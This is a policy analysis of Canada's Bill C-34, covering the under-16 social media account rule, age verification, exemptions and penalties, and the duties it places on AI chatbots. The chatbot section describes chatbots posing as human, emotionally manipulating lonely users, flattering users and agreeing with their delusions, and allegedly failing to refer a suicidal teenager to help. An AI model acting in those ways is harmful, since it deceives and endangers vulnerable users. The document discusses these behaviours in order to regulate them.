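Neither the chatbot ban in resolution 24360 nor C-34's under-16 account rule would have affected Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT in 2025. She had turned 16 in August 2023, nearly two years before OpenAI flagged her, and was 17 when it banned her first account. At most, C-34 could have given her whatever design features the regulations require for children, and those would have stopped applying when she turned 18, six months before she attacked the school.

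According to the US criminal complaint, Van Rootselaar met her alleged accomplice in 2023, when she was 15 or 16, on Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats. Supporters of a ban could argue from this that the harm began earlier, but a rule about holding accounts would not have kept her off Omegle, which did not require one.

Politicians have used the shooting to argue for a law best known for its youth ban. MediaPolicy.ca reported that Miller told the heritage committee on 1 December that Tumbler Ridge was an example of people "taking it out on others" after exposure to hate online. His example does not support an age limit of 16, and keeping students off ChatGPT would not have protected those who died. It may be a fair argument for regulating what platforms promote.

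The second account is more relevant to the bans because it shows how easily a determined user can return to a service after the company closes her account. The age checks in C-34 would not solve that problem. They would apply to social media accounts and pornography, and operators could use the personal information they collect only to check age, so they could not keep it to recognize users they had banned.

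## The under-16 account rule in Bill C-34

Sections 26 to 30 of the Digital Safety Act contain the under-16 account rule and the exemption from it. If Cabinet brings the rule into force before the Commission can grant exemptions, users under 16 will lose accounts on platforms that the Commission later finds safe enough to exempt.

### Which services the rule could cover

The rule would apply only to *regulated* social media services that Cabinet names, individually or by class, under section 27(5). A service is regulated under section 6 if it has at least the number of users Cabinet sets. Cabinet can also add a smaller service if there is a significant risk that harmful content is accessible on it.

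In the second step, the bill doesn't require Cabinet to apply a test of risk or consult the Commission first. Cabinet could name Instagram and leave out YouTube without finding that Instagram is worse for 14-year-olds. This lets ministers react quickly when teenagers move to a new app. It also gives every large platform a reason to lobby them, because a company that stays off the list doesn't need an exemption.

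Two exclusions protect private conversation. Section 10 excludes services that only let users reach people they have chosen, which probably covers most ordinary messaging apps. Section 11 does the same for the private messaging features of larger platforms. But one account usually gives access to both the public feed and private messages, so a 15-year-old who lost her Instagram account would probably lose her messages there too. An operator could try offering under-16s a messaging-only account, which section 11 appears to allow, although the bill does not address the case directly.

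The rule covers holding an account, so a 15-year-old could still watch or read anything a platform shows to logged-out users. That keeps some useful material open to her, but without some of the bill's protections. For example, section 35's requirement that platforms offer tools for blocking other users applies only to account holders.

### What an operator would have to do

Section 27(1) would require the operator of a named service to use adequate age verification or age estimation "designed to prevent" anyone under 16 from having an account. The operator would therefore have to check existing accounts as well as new ones. A single 15-year-old having an account would not by itself put the operator in breach, because the duty is to use adequate measures.

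The bill has no exception for a child whose parents agree to an account. Canadian Heritage's *Statement by Minister Miller on protecting children in the digital age* (2026) reports that on 27 November Miller and his provincial counterparts discussed how online safety laws must recognize "the critical role of parents in making informed decisions". The account rule would not let parents decide whether their 15-year-old could have an account. Neither the parents nor the child would face a penalty if the child got one anyway. For example, a 14-year-old who borrowed her sister's ID to open an account would not break any rule in the Digital Safety Act.

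The Commission would judge whether an operator's age checks are adequate. Under section 27(2) of the House of Commons of Canada text, it must be satisfied that they:

- are effective;
- collect and use personal information only to check age;
- destroy information collected for that purpose once the check is complete;
- protect the information until then;
- meet any other requirement in the regulations.

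Under section 27(3), operators do not have to use measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". Operators can rely on this to refuse an excessive measure, but it doesn't stop them from adopting one out of caution. A platform could demand ID from everyone who looks under 30 without breaking section 27(3).

Section 28 would let the Commission set further measures by regulation, which it might use to deal with users who open a new account after losing their first. Cabinet would choose which services these measures apply to, and the list could differ from the one under section 27. The Commission would have to publish its draft regulations for comment, consult the Privacy Commissioner, and tell him why if it rejected his advice.

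### How the age checks would work

A platform would probably start with the information it already has about a user. An account opened in 2009 almost certainly belongs to an adult, and so does one whose owner posts about mortgage rates. MediaPolicy.ca expects most adults to pass the age check this way, without providing any proof of age.

Users whom the platform cannot clear this way might scan their faces. Software trained on the faces of people of known age would estimate each user's age, and the platform would accept anyone whose estimate was high enough. The others would need to show a document. Typically, a user photographs an ID card and takes a selfie, and the platform or an outside company checks that the two match and that the user is old enough.

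Estimates of age from a face are least useful close to the age limit, where a small error can put someone on the wrong side. Suppose the software misses by 1.2 years on average, is as likely to guess too high as too low, and has errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A platform could accept everyone who appears to be at least 16, or add a buffer and accept only those who appear to be at least 18.

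| Actual age | Share who appear under 16 | Share who appear under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 84% | 99% |
| 15 | 63% | 95% |
| 16 | 37% | 84% |
| 17 | 16% | 63% |
| 20 | under 1% | 5% |

Without the buffer, the software would pass 37% of 15-year-olds. The buffer would cut this to 5%, but the platform would then have to ask most 16- and 17-year-olds for a document. Canada has very roughly 900,000 people in that age group. If all of them had accounts and scanned their faces, about 660,000 would need a document to keep an account the law allows with the buffer, compared with about 240,000 without it. Real software may be better or worse, and platforms would clear some of these users in other ways.

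Most people the software stopped could still get through with ID. The number wrongly shut out would depend on how many have no suitable document, don't want to share one or fail the ID match. Each percentage point of error remaining after the ID check would block about 9,000 people aged 16 and 17, so 5% would block about 45,000.

The bill requires age checks to be "effective" but sets no numerical standard. A platform can catch more 15-year-olds by turning away more 17-year-olds, and a single accuracy figure would not show that tradeoff. The Commission should set separate limits for wrongly admitting under-16s and wrongly rejecting older users, and require platforms to publish their results by age.

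A 17-year-old who is wrongly blocked would also have no right of appeal under sections 27 to 30. She could write to the Commission under section 65, which lets anyone in Canada make submissions about an operator's measures. The Commission could pass her submission on to the platform, but section 65 would not require either of them to restore her account.

### What happens to the data

The privacy tests are strict about ID documents and face scans, which a platform would collect only to check age and would have to destroy afterwards. They are much looser about the search and posting history that platforms would use to confirm that most adults are old enough. Platforms collected that history to run their services and sell advertising, so the duty to destroy data collected for age checks would not seem to apply to it. The deletion rule would therefore offer the least protection under the method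 that affects the most people. That method would also give platforms a lawful reason to keep analysing what their users post.

Deletion also makes mistakes harder to investigate, because once a platform destroys a face scan, nobody can find out why the software misjudged the person's age. The Commission could instead have operators test their software on volunteers of known age, which would produce error rates without anyone storing the public's documents.

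A strict deletion rule would reduce the damage from a data breach, but it cannot help people who are unwilling or unable to show ID. *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (LeBrun, 2026) reported in November that advocacy groups were warning of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may use a false name online, and a homeless 17-year-old may have no ID. Platforms would need another way to let them in, and the bill does not require one.

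An exemption from the account rule would not end age checks on a platform. Section 22 requires separate checks, with an age limit of 18, on any regulated service whose operator has reason to suspect that users can access pornography there. Section 21 requires design features for children, such as special account options and parental controls, which are hard to offer without some idea of which users are children. The bill doesn't require platforms to verify ages for that purpose, but many would probably estimate them.

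Parliament is also considering Bill S-209, an age-check bill for access to pornography sponsored by Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne. It passed the Senate in April, and the House has since sent it to committee with the government's support. In *The Age Verification Bill That Won't Die*, Geist (2026) warns that it defines pornography differently from C-34, adds a second set of penalties and could let the Commission seek orders to block websites. If both bills pass, a platform may have to satisfy two tests for the same user.

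### How a platform would earn an exemption

An operator seeking an exemption from the account rule would have to apply to the Commission under section 29. The Commission could exempt the service if it was satisfied that the operator "provides adequate safeguards" on the service to protect children. It could attach conditions, presumably including an expiry date. The operator's other duties would still apply.

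The bill does not define adequate safeguards. Cabinet may set criteria that the Commission must consider, and section 30 allows the Commission to publish guidelines, but neither has to do so. The Commission also has no deadline for deciding an application. According to MediaPolicy.ca, platforms get an exemption by having their digital safety plans approved. That may well be how it works in practice, although section 29 does not mention the plans.

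Some supporters think the exemption is the best part of the bill. Matheson (2026), in *Canada Is Not Banning Teenagers from Social Media*, argues that news coverage was wrong to liken the bill to Australia's ban, because Canada would exempt any company that can prove its product is safe for children. He thinks this changes the question from whether to keep children off social media to whether companies can build social media that is good enough for them. Similarly, the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* argues that digital services should be responsible for the risks because they design the algorithms that spread harmful content.

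One good reason for the exemption is that it encourages companies to make their products safer for teenagers. A flat ban does not, because a company cannot have 14-year-olds as users either way. Under section 29, a company that fixed its recommendations and turned off endless scrolling for teenagers could win back a large group of future adult customers. But this incentive works only if the company can find out what the Commission wants and apply for an exemption within a reasonable time.

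### Ban first, exempt later

The bill doesn't guarantee that companies can apply for an exemption before the rule starts. Cabinet would start the rule by bringing section 27 into force, setting the user threshold and naming the services, all of which it can do without the Commission. An exemption requires a working Commission, which doesn't exist yet, so Geist criticizes the bill for "banning first and exempting later".

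Miller's remarks suggest that the rule will come first. Two days after he tabled the bill, he called the ban a "protective layer" and said he expected a "rapid" timeline for it once the bill became law (Taylor, 2026, *Big Tech needs 'to come to the table'*). At least one industry group feared that companies could wait months or years for a way to seek an exemption, and argued that such a delay would remove their incentive to improve safety.

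The government has not given a date for when the Commission will be ready. When the bill appeared, officials estimated that it would take 18 months, in line with the figure Mantle cited in the House. Miller shared the concern about the wait but could not give a date, according to The Canadian Press' *Miller says government moving quickly* (2026). At an October conference in Montreal where Miller also spoke, Alex Munter, the head of the Canadian Medical Association, said the work could take twice as long as officials had estimated. Australia's eSafety Commissioner told the conference that a regulator takes time to establish and that hers had faced resistance from the big platforms. Miller said he was not "naive" about possible resistance but expected the Canadian regulator to have a healthy back and forth with industry.

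If the rule started straight away and the first exemption came 18 months later, everyone aged 14 and a half or older at the start would turn 16 before any platform could let them back in. If Munter is right about the delay, the same would be true of everyone aged 13 or older. The "earned exemption" that Liberal MPs describe would come too late for these teenagers, so they would be banned until they turned 16.

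Some Liberals seem to expect the opposite order. At a public roundtable on the bill in October, Liberal MP Vince Gasparro said his "hope is that we don't have to ban anything" (Ahmed, 2026, *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34*). The article describes the ban as something the regulator could impose on services that refuse to comply. That would be a more sensible law, but under C-34 as tabled, the ban applies to every service Cabinet names, including one that has obeyed every other rule.

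If the rule took effect before the Commission existed, there would also be no one to enforce it, because only the Commission can decide whether an operator's age checks are adequate or penalize it if they are not. A new Commission could still penalize platforms for breaches from before its first member took office, because the three-year limit for issuing a notice of violation runs from the day the Commission becomes aware of the breach.

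Emily Laidlaw's proposal to delay the account rule until the Commission can vet platforms' safety plans would solve most of these problems. Cabinet could do this without an amendment, because section 130 allows it to bring provisions into force on different days. It could set up the Commission and open applications long before bringing section 27 into force. An amendment is still worth having, because without one the sequence depends on ministers who have promised to move quickly.

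Waiting for a regulator would leave children for another year or more on platforms that the government considers unsafe, but a ban without a regulator might not keep many of them off. OpenMedia told the committee that studies in Australia found 70% to 85% of under-16s still on social media after the ban there. Starting early would also be hard to reverse, because even if platforms restored teenagers' accounts, millions of adults would already have gone through age checks.

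A delay with no limit would let both the government and the platforms stall. Parliament should make the Commission publish its standard for exemptions by a fixed date, give companies a few months to apply, and then start the rule for every service that has not applied or has failed to meet the standard. A company with a pending application could keep its teenage users until the Commission decides, provided the Commission also has a deadline for its decision.

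### The Commission and its interim chairperson

Cabinet would appoint the Commission's three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. The Commission could summon witnesses, compel documents, send inspectors and order an operator to change its practices. It could also have the Federal Court enforce its orders. Section 125 would let Cabinet recover some or all of the Commission's costs from the companies it regulates.

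The chairperson could grant exemptions before any other members of the Commission are appointed. Under section 23 of the Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, the chairperson alone would be the Commission, with all of its powers, until at least two other members are in office. Once the relevant sections were in force, Cabinet could appoint one person, who could accept an application and exempt a platform the same week. Section 29 doesn't require criteria or guidelines to exist first. The 18 months is therefore an estimate of how long it takes to build a working regulator, and the legal minimum is much shorter.

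Using this power to exempt platforms quickly would be risky. A chairperson with hardly any staff could do little to test a company's claims about its own safety. An early exemption for TikTok or Instagram would look like a favour, and one based on weak evidence could leave children exposed to harm. The chairperson could also approve age checks and impose penalties on some of the world's largest companies. The regulations would still take time, because a lone chairperson would have to publish them for comment and consult the Privacy Commissioner, as a full Commission would.

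An interim chairperson would do better to hire staff and begin work on the guidelines, and leave the exemptions to a full Commission. This would work only if Cabinet held back the account rule in the meantime.

### The penalties

An operator that broke the account rule would commit a *violation*, for which the Commission could impose a penalty without going to court. The maximum penalty is the greater of $10 million and 3% of the operator's gross global revenue in the previous financial year. The 3% figure is greater for operators with revenue above about $333 million. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so Meta could not lower the maximum by putting Instagram's Canadian business in a small subsidiary.

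| Annual global revenue | Maximum penalty for one violation | Maximum fine for defying an order |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $333 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |

Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue that broke the rule for 30 days could in theory face $900 million in penalties. The Commission would be unlikely to go that far, because section 85 limits the purpose of a penalty to promoting compliance, and the Commission must consider the company's ability to pay and what it gained from the violation.

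An operator could avoid liability by showing *due diligence*, meaning that it took reasonable care to prevent the violation. A platform that used well-tested software and dealt promptly with its known weaknesses would have a strong defence, even if thousands of 15-year-olds got through, but a platform that relied on users to state their date of birth would not. This defence is another reason for the Commission to publish standards for age checks early, because until it does, neither side can be confident about what counts as reasonable care.

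The larger fines in the last column are for *offences*, which the government would have to prosecute in court. Failing to keep under-16s out is not an offence in itself, but refusing a Commission order to fix age checks could be. Misleading the Commission is also an offence, so a platform that lied about its error rates could face the higher maximum of 5% of revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. On summary conviction, a simpler procedure, the maximum is 4% or $15 million. The government cannot pursue the same act as both a violation and an offence.

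These amounts are large enough to matter to the biggest platforms. For a small forum, a $10 million maximum could exceed everything it has ever earned, so it might block Canadian teenagers, or all Canadians, to avoid the risk. The forum would face this risk only if Cabinet regulated it and named it under section 27. Keldon Bester told Collins in a September interview that he wanted the government to protect smaller players when it implements the bill. Cabinet could provide much of that protection by aiming the account rule at the largest services.

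### What witnesses want to change

The heritage committee had studied young people and social media before it received C-34, and it did not ask for this rule. In June, it made 13 recommendations, including an enforceable duty of care and an independent regulator. *The Wrong Ban* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the committee considered banning both targeted advertising to children and children's access to social media, but recommended only the advertising ban. The government rejected that ban and put the under-16 account rule in its bill.

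Geist is right that this is an odd choice. Targeted advertising rewards platforms for collecting data about children and keeping them on the app, and banning it would not have required adults to show ID. But the ban would not have protected children from bullying or sexual extortion, so it could not have entirely replaced the account rule.

OpenMedia's executive director, Matt Hatfield, asked the committee on 17 November to drop the age limits. According to Schuler, the group calls them "performative" and says the government's expert panel never recommended them. If MPs keep the limits, OpenMedia wants no young person to lose an account until the Commission has decided which practices would give platforms a fair chance to keep their young users. It also wants platforms to be allowed to use only age checks that the Privacy Commissioner has evaluated and approved.

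The first request would have much the same effect as Laidlaw's delay. The second would give the Privacy Commissioner a veto, whereas C-34 only requires that he be consulted on the Commission's regulations and guidelines and gives him no role in approving a particular company's method. He may also lose some of his current powers. Karadeglija (2026), in *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*, reported in July that the government planned to have the new regulator enforce privacy rules too and take over his oversight of tech companies. The regulator that wants age checks to catch as many 15-year-olds as possible would then also judge whether they collect too much data. OpenMedia's proposal would keep those two jobs separate, but the Privacy Commissioner would need the staff and technical knowledge to test the products.

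OpenMedia also wants to require a full quorum of commissioners before the new Commission can act, and to give MPs from all parties a chance to vet the nominees. A quorum requirement would prevent one person from holding all the Commission's powers. But it would also delay the first exemptions, so MPs should adopt it only if they delay the account rule too.

In *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids' online safety*, the Canadian Bar Association also calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Those rights support arguments both for and against the account rule, because a 15-year-old has an interest in being safe online and also in speaking, learning and keeping up friendships there.

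Other witnesses wanted the government to prepare young people for social media as well as restrict it. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the committee that regulation should be part of a wider effort to educate young people about the online world and expand mental health services. MediaPolicy.ca, which summarized her testimony, points out that the provinces are responsible for both. Some witnesses suggested something like a boating licence, to teach young people to use the platforms safely. This would address a weakness of any age limit, which does not by itself prepare teenagers for the accounts they can open at 16.

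Miller, who is considering whether to add gaming platforms such as Roblox, described gaming as under-studied compared with traditional social media, Collins reported.

Section 5 already provides a way to study gaming before regulating it. The minister can direct the Commission to analyse a type of online service, and if the Commission finds a significant risk of harm to children, Cabinet can regulate that type of service. But this process needs a Commission, and the account rule would still not apply.

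Miller's original worry about intruding on private messages should not stop him from covering games. The law could cover open chat with strangers, while the exclusion in section 11 would still protect conversations among friends a player has chosen. But banning accounts would be a drastic way to make open chat safer. Many children use Roblox mainly to play, and a platform may be able to switch off open chat for them without closing their accounts. Miller should first try the design rules that section 5 makes possible.

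### The three-year review

Section 129 requires the minister to start a review of the account rule and its exemption within three years of the section coming into force. The bill sets no deadline for completing the review, but the report must reach Parliament within a year of its completion. The rule would stay in force whatever the review found, unless Parliament or Cabinet acted.

Cabinet would also choose when the three years begin, because section 129, like every other provision, needs an order to come into force. If the three years began on the same day as the rule, and the Commission took as long to set up as Munter fears, the review could be due before the Commission had decided on any exemption. Reviewers could then study the ban but not the incentive that is supposed to justify it. Parliament could avoid this by counting the three years from the Commission's first decision on an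 exemption and requiring an earlier report on how many people the age checks had wrongly blocked.

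## The duties on AI chatbots in Bill C-34

On the day Miller tabled the bill, officials gave two reasons for not setting a minimum age for chatbots. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa introduces bill to ban social media for kids under 16*, they said there was less robust evidence of harm than for social media, and that companies could make chatbots safer by design. The second reason depends on whether the law would make companies do so. Sections 48 to 58 of the Digital Safety Act are meant to do this, but they are looser than the social media sections in several places.

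### What counts as a chatbot service

An AI system has to meet all five conditions in the House of Commons of Canada text:

1. It communicates over the Internet.
2. It is available on a website or app that the public in Canada can access.
3. It converses in ordinary language and gives adaptive, human-like responses.
4. People can use it, over multiple interactions or sessions, to simulate a sustained human-like relationship.
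5. It generates responses that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance.

The fourth condition brings general assistants into scope. A user can ask ChatGPT to play a romantic partner and return to it every night, though OpenAI did not build it for that purpose.

| Product | Online and open to the public | Generates human-like conversation | Can simulate a lasting relationship | Chatbot service? |
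|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant such as ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user asks | Yes |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop's customer-service bot | Yes | Only if it runs on a generative model | Depends on how far it strays from orders and returns | Usually not |
| School tutor | Depends on who can log in | Yes | Depends on its memory and manner | Unclear |

A shop's bot that picks from prepared answers does not meet the fifth condition. A shop's bot built on the same kind of model as ChatGPT is harder to classify, especially if it can also discuss personal matters such as a customer's divorce. Cabinet could settle such cases, because section 2(7) excludes any system that serves only a purpose specified in regulations.

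An AI tutor that any parent can download is open to the public, but one that only a single school board's students can use may not be. If the downloadable tutor also remembers a student, praises her and asks about her day, she could treat it as a friend. An exclusion for tutoring might not cover it, because it would do more than tutor. This result is sensible, since a lonely child can confide in a homework helper as easily as in a companion app.

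Toys are a more serious gap. The pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed pointed out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the definition does not clearly cover AI plush toys and learning robots, because the child talks to a device instead of a website or app. The Commission could argue that a toy with a phone app for set-up qualifies, but Parliament should not rely on that argument to cover products for five-year-olds.

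A chatbot inside a social media app can also meet the definition on its own. Meta offers its assistant both in Instagram and on a separate site. If Cabinet named Instagram under the account rule, a 15-year-old would probably lose the assistant there along with her account, but C-34 would not stop her from using it on the separate site.

### Which chatbots the Act would regulate

The duties apply only to *regulated* chatbot services. Section 7 defines these as services that reach a user threshold set by Cabinet, plus any smaller ones that Cabinet designates. Until Cabinet sets the threshold, no chatbot, including ChatGPT, has duties under the Act. BetaKit reported that the government wants to cover services with a large user base in Canada, with thresholds similar to those in its online streaming and news laws.

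Cabinet could designate a smaller chatbot if it "poses a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada". It could designate a small social media service only if the risk is that harmful content is accessible on it. The broader test suits chatbots because a companion app can harm users by making them dependent on it, without producing anything on the bill's list of harmful content.

However, Cabinet would have to designate small services one at a time. Companion apps are cheap to build on another company's model, and an operator could close one and reopen it under a new name. Section 7(2) is a better tool because it lets Cabinet define types of chatbot service and set a different user threshold for each. The threshold could be, say, a million users for general assistants and 10,000 for companions. Cabinet would still have to define "companion", but mistakes would matter less than under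 a ban because a large assistant would be regulated either way.

Officials expected the bill's regulations to take effect six to eight months after royal assent, up to a year before the Commission was due to be operating. The main chatbot duties are in the Act itself, so they could apply as soon as Cabinet sets the threshold, with no working regulator to judge whether operators were complying.

### Harmful content

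Section 49 requires operators to use measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that a chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The Government of Canada's summary lists the bill's seven categories of harmful content. The examples below illustrate these categories, but several of the definitions depend on the context of the communication.

| Category | Possible example from a chatbot |
|---|---|
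| Intimate content communicated without consent | A realistic fake nude of a classmate |
| Content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor | Explicit sexual role-play with a child character |
| Content that induces a child to harm themselves | Advice to a 14-year-old on how to starve herself |
| Content used to bully a child | A humiliating song about a named student |
| Content that foments hatred | An essay vilifying a religious group |
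| Content that incites violence | Encouragement to attack a school |
| Terrorism or violent extremism content | Training for a politically motivated attack |

C-63 used the same seven categories for social media, where one person posts something and others see it, but they fit chatbots less well. The bullying category, for example, depends on someone communicating the content in order to threaten, intimidate or humiliate a child. A chatbot that writes a cruel song on request has no such purpose, and it gives the song to the bully rather than the victim. The Commission would probably have to look at the user's purpose instead.

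The list also leaves out bad medical advice and instructions for taking drugs. Sexual role-play with a child could fall under the second category, but written erotica about adults does not, so section 49 would not stop a companion chatbot from writing it for a 14-year-old. Sexual conversations with young people were one of La Barbera's reasons for wanting a ban.

### Harmful behaviour

Section 53 requires operators to take adequate measures to reduce the risk of four kinds of chatbot behaviour. One is posing as a human, which DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes as prohibited. The requirement is weaker than a prohibition, since a chatbot that told one user it was human would not by itself put its operator in breach.

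**Posing as human.** This covers any deception about being an AI system. A companion called Emma, with a job and a flat in Halifax, may be acceptable if the user knows that Emma is software. A nine-year-old might not know, even with a label on the screen. As arcanistzed notes, labels help, but training the model not to claim to be human is more reliable than adding instructions or filters later. A small company that rents its model from a larger one usually can't retrain it.

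**Posing as a licensed professional.** This applies only when a chatbot poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and gives advice, based on that deception, that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on. An assistant can answer medical questions if it does not pretend to be a doctor. "Therapist" characters are a harder case because provinces differ on whether therapists need a licence.

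**Manipulative emotional engagement.** The bill targets techniques that encourage an emotional attachment and may lead the user to "withdraw socially or disconnect from reality". A chatbot that repeatedly pleads with a lonely teenager not to log off would probably be covered, but one that is just kind and always available might not be, even if the teenager stops seeing her friends.

This is the most important of the four for companion apps and the hardest to apply. The bill does not define "manipulative", and arcanistzed warns that an operator may have to examine a user's relationship with the chatbot across many conversations. That could mean keeping a file of intimate details on every user. Operators could avoid much of this monitoring by running long test conversations with simulated teenagers and counting how often the chatbot uses guilt or flattery to keep them talking.

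**Encouraging self-harm, suicide or serious violence.** This overlaps with the harmful content categories but protects adults as well as children from being encouraged to harm themselves.

The list does not include sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said Ottawa would have to go further to address it, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). He is right, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion about his neighbours can do great damage even if it does nothing to build an attachment. The Commission could add sycophancy by regulation under section 53(e).

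Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, objects to that power. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, he calls it a "trust the government" provision with no stated limits. The Commission would have to consider freedom of expression and publish its draft for comment, but the bill sets no test for what it can add. Parliament could require evidence that any added behaviour poses a significant risk of harm. That test would probably cover sycophancy but should exclude a chatbot's unpopular opinions.

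### A 15-year-old in crisis

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot at one in the morning that she has been thinking about killing herself. Section 51 requires the chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct her to a crisis service. The crisis service must suit her situation, be available at that moment and let her talk to a person, so a clinic that is closed at that hour would not qualify. Canada's 9-8-8 suicide line and Kids Help Phone should meet these requirements, since they take calls and texts day and night.

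The same duty applies to users of every age. It also applies when a user expresses an intention to self-harm or to commit serious violence. For suicide, the trigger is "suicidal ideation", so the user does not need to have a plan or say that they intend to act. The operator does not have to tell the user's parents, call an ambulance or find out whether the user contacted the service. The Commission could require more under section 52.

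Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI over her daughter Alice's suicide, alleges that ChatGPT never made such a referral. According to Global News' *‘My daughter is gone’: Mother alleges ChatGPT failed her family, files lawsuit*, Alice and her girlfriend both turned to ChatGPT in Alice's final days, and it urged neither of them to get help. If the allegation is true and either of them expressed Alice's suicidal thoughts as her own, section 51 would have required a different response. It is less clear what the section would require if a girlfriend asked how to help, because it covers thoughts that the user expresses.

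#### Detection and false alarms

The service must first recognize what a teenager means. "I want to kill myself" is easy to detect, but "everyone would be better off without me" is harder. Other teenagers will write that a math test makes them want to die without meaning it. Section 51 sets no accuracy standard, and it does not limit the duty to "adequate" measures, as sections 49 and 53 do. Read literally, it requires measures that work every time, which no detector can achieve. An operator that missed a case would have to rely on the due diligence defence, so it would have good reason to interrupt conversations even when the signs are weak.

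Suppose a chatbot has a million users in a week and 1,500 of them express suicidal thoughts. Its detector catches 95% of those users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would interrupt 1,425 people who expressed suicidal thoughts, miss 75, and interrupt about 5,000 others unnecessarily. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the type of interruption matters. Showing 5,000 people a helpline number they didn't need would do little harm, but locking them out would be much worse, particularly for those writing about a friend's death.

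The bill does not specify how long an interruption must last or whether the conversation can resume. It is also unclear whether a sympathetic reply with a helpline number counts as an interruption if the chatbot then continues the conversation.

Neilson argues that section 51 would force companies to monitor everything, and that people would avoid lawful subjects as a result. Section 12 doesn't require operators to search for harmful content, but this doesn't resolve his concern, because a user's own suicidal thoughts are not harmful content under the bill. But a chatbot already has to process every message to reply to it. Software can detect a crisis then without anyone at the company reading the conversation or keeping a record of it. The Commission should require operators to detect crises this way where possible.

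Neilson also writes that services would have to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the RCMP. Section 51 requires the chatbot to direct the user to help, but it does not require the operator to send the user's messages to anyone.

#### Does breaking off help?

Clinical research supports referring her to a person more clearly than it supports ending the conversation. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 and found they became less suicidal during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway.

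Gould also led an experiment in six New York high schools, published in 2005, which found that asking students about suicide did not make them more distressed or suicidal. This suggests that raising the subject is not dangerous in itself, although a chatbot, unlike a questionnaire, can encourage a student to act.

A 2019 randomized trial by Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock is closer to the situation in section 51. They studied users of Koko, a mental health app, after software had flagged their posts as signs of a crisis. All of the users received referrals to crisis services, and some also received a short exercise on what might stop them from using those services. Among those who answered a follow-up some hours later, the exercise increased use of crisis services by 23%. Fewer than half answered, and Morris had co-founded Koko, so the result needs to be replicated. People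 who didn't use the referral often said they just wanted to chat.

None of these studies tested a chatbot that stops talking. A 15-year-old who just wants to chat could easily ignore a phone number on a frozen screen. She might also feel rejected and keep such thoughts to herself next time. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a chatbot that keeps talking may respond well at first but handle later messages badly.

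The Commission should begin by requiring a short pause, in which the chatbot explains why it has stopped, offers the crisis line and asks what makes it hard to call. The conversation could then resume under tighter limits. Large operators would have enough cases to compare versions in randomized trials and learn which one helps more people reach a person.

Any version would send more teenagers to crisis lines, but C-34 does not fund anyone to respond to them. Charlotte Moore Hepburn's advice to the committee to expand mental health services is therefore relevant to section 51 too.

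### Protections specific to children

Three of the seven harmful content categories are specifically about children. The design features for children in section 21 would also apply to chatbots. Section 21 would require nothing until the Commission makes regulations, which could require parental controls, reminders to take a break or a ban on romantic role-play with minors.

To decide who gets these features, many operators would probably estimate users' ages from their conversations, which can reveal far more about a person than a face scan. The bill's deletion rules for age checks would not cover estimates that operators choose to make to comply with section 21. General privacy law would still apply, but the Commission should extend the deletion rules to these estimates.

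The bill sets no general minimum age for chatbots, but some would have to check ages because section 22's age checks for pornography apply to them too. An operator might check only the users who turn on an adult mode, or it could avoid the checks by blocking explicit images for everyone.

The bill defines pornographic content as visual, so an assistant that generates explicit pictures would need age checks, but a companion that writes explicit stories would not. A 14-year-old could therefore have months of sexual conversation with a chatbot without an age check. Parliament should extend section 22 to chatbots that offer sexual role-play in text, with an exception for sexual health information.

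### What users and the public would learn

Operators would have to publish user guidelines describing their safety measures and let users easily flag harmful content, harmful behaviour or a failure to respond to a crisis. A contact person, whom the bill calls a *resource person*, would receive users' concerns and direct them to the company's complaints process or the Commission.

The digital safety plan would cover the risks of harmful content and behaviour, the operator's measures against them and the operator's assessment of how well those measures work. It would also summarize the operator's research on those risks, including design features that could cause significant psychological harm. This is close to the disclosure Geist (2026) called for in March.

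The plan's biggest weakness is that an operator would not have to assess how well its measures for users in crisis work. The operator would have to describe how it complies with section 51, but the required assessment of effectiveness covers only harmful content and harmful behaviour. It would not have to report how often it interrupted users or how many of them then sought help, though the Commission could require these figures by regulation.

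Accredited researchers could not easily fill the gap. They could ask the Commission for access to the data behind a plan, but the list of available data leaves out conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it also means researchers could not use this route to read what a chatbot said to someone in crisis. Parliament could allow a narrow exception for users who consent.

### How the drafting differs from the social media duties

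Section 32 is the social media counterpart of section 49, and its drafting is more careful.

| | Social media services | Chatbot services |
|---|---|---|
| Factors for judging adequate measures against harmful content | Effectiveness, size, technical and financial capacity, discrimination, and others set by regulation | None listed |
| Users' expression | Operators need not use measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit it | No equivalent |
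| Reply to a user who flags something | Receipt and outcome | Receipt only |
| Figures in the safety plan | Volume of harmful content as well as flags | Flags only |
| Labels on realistic synthetic content | Yes, where reasonable and within criteria set by regulation | No |

BetaKit reported that both kinds of service would have to label synthetic material, but the bill requires this only of social media.

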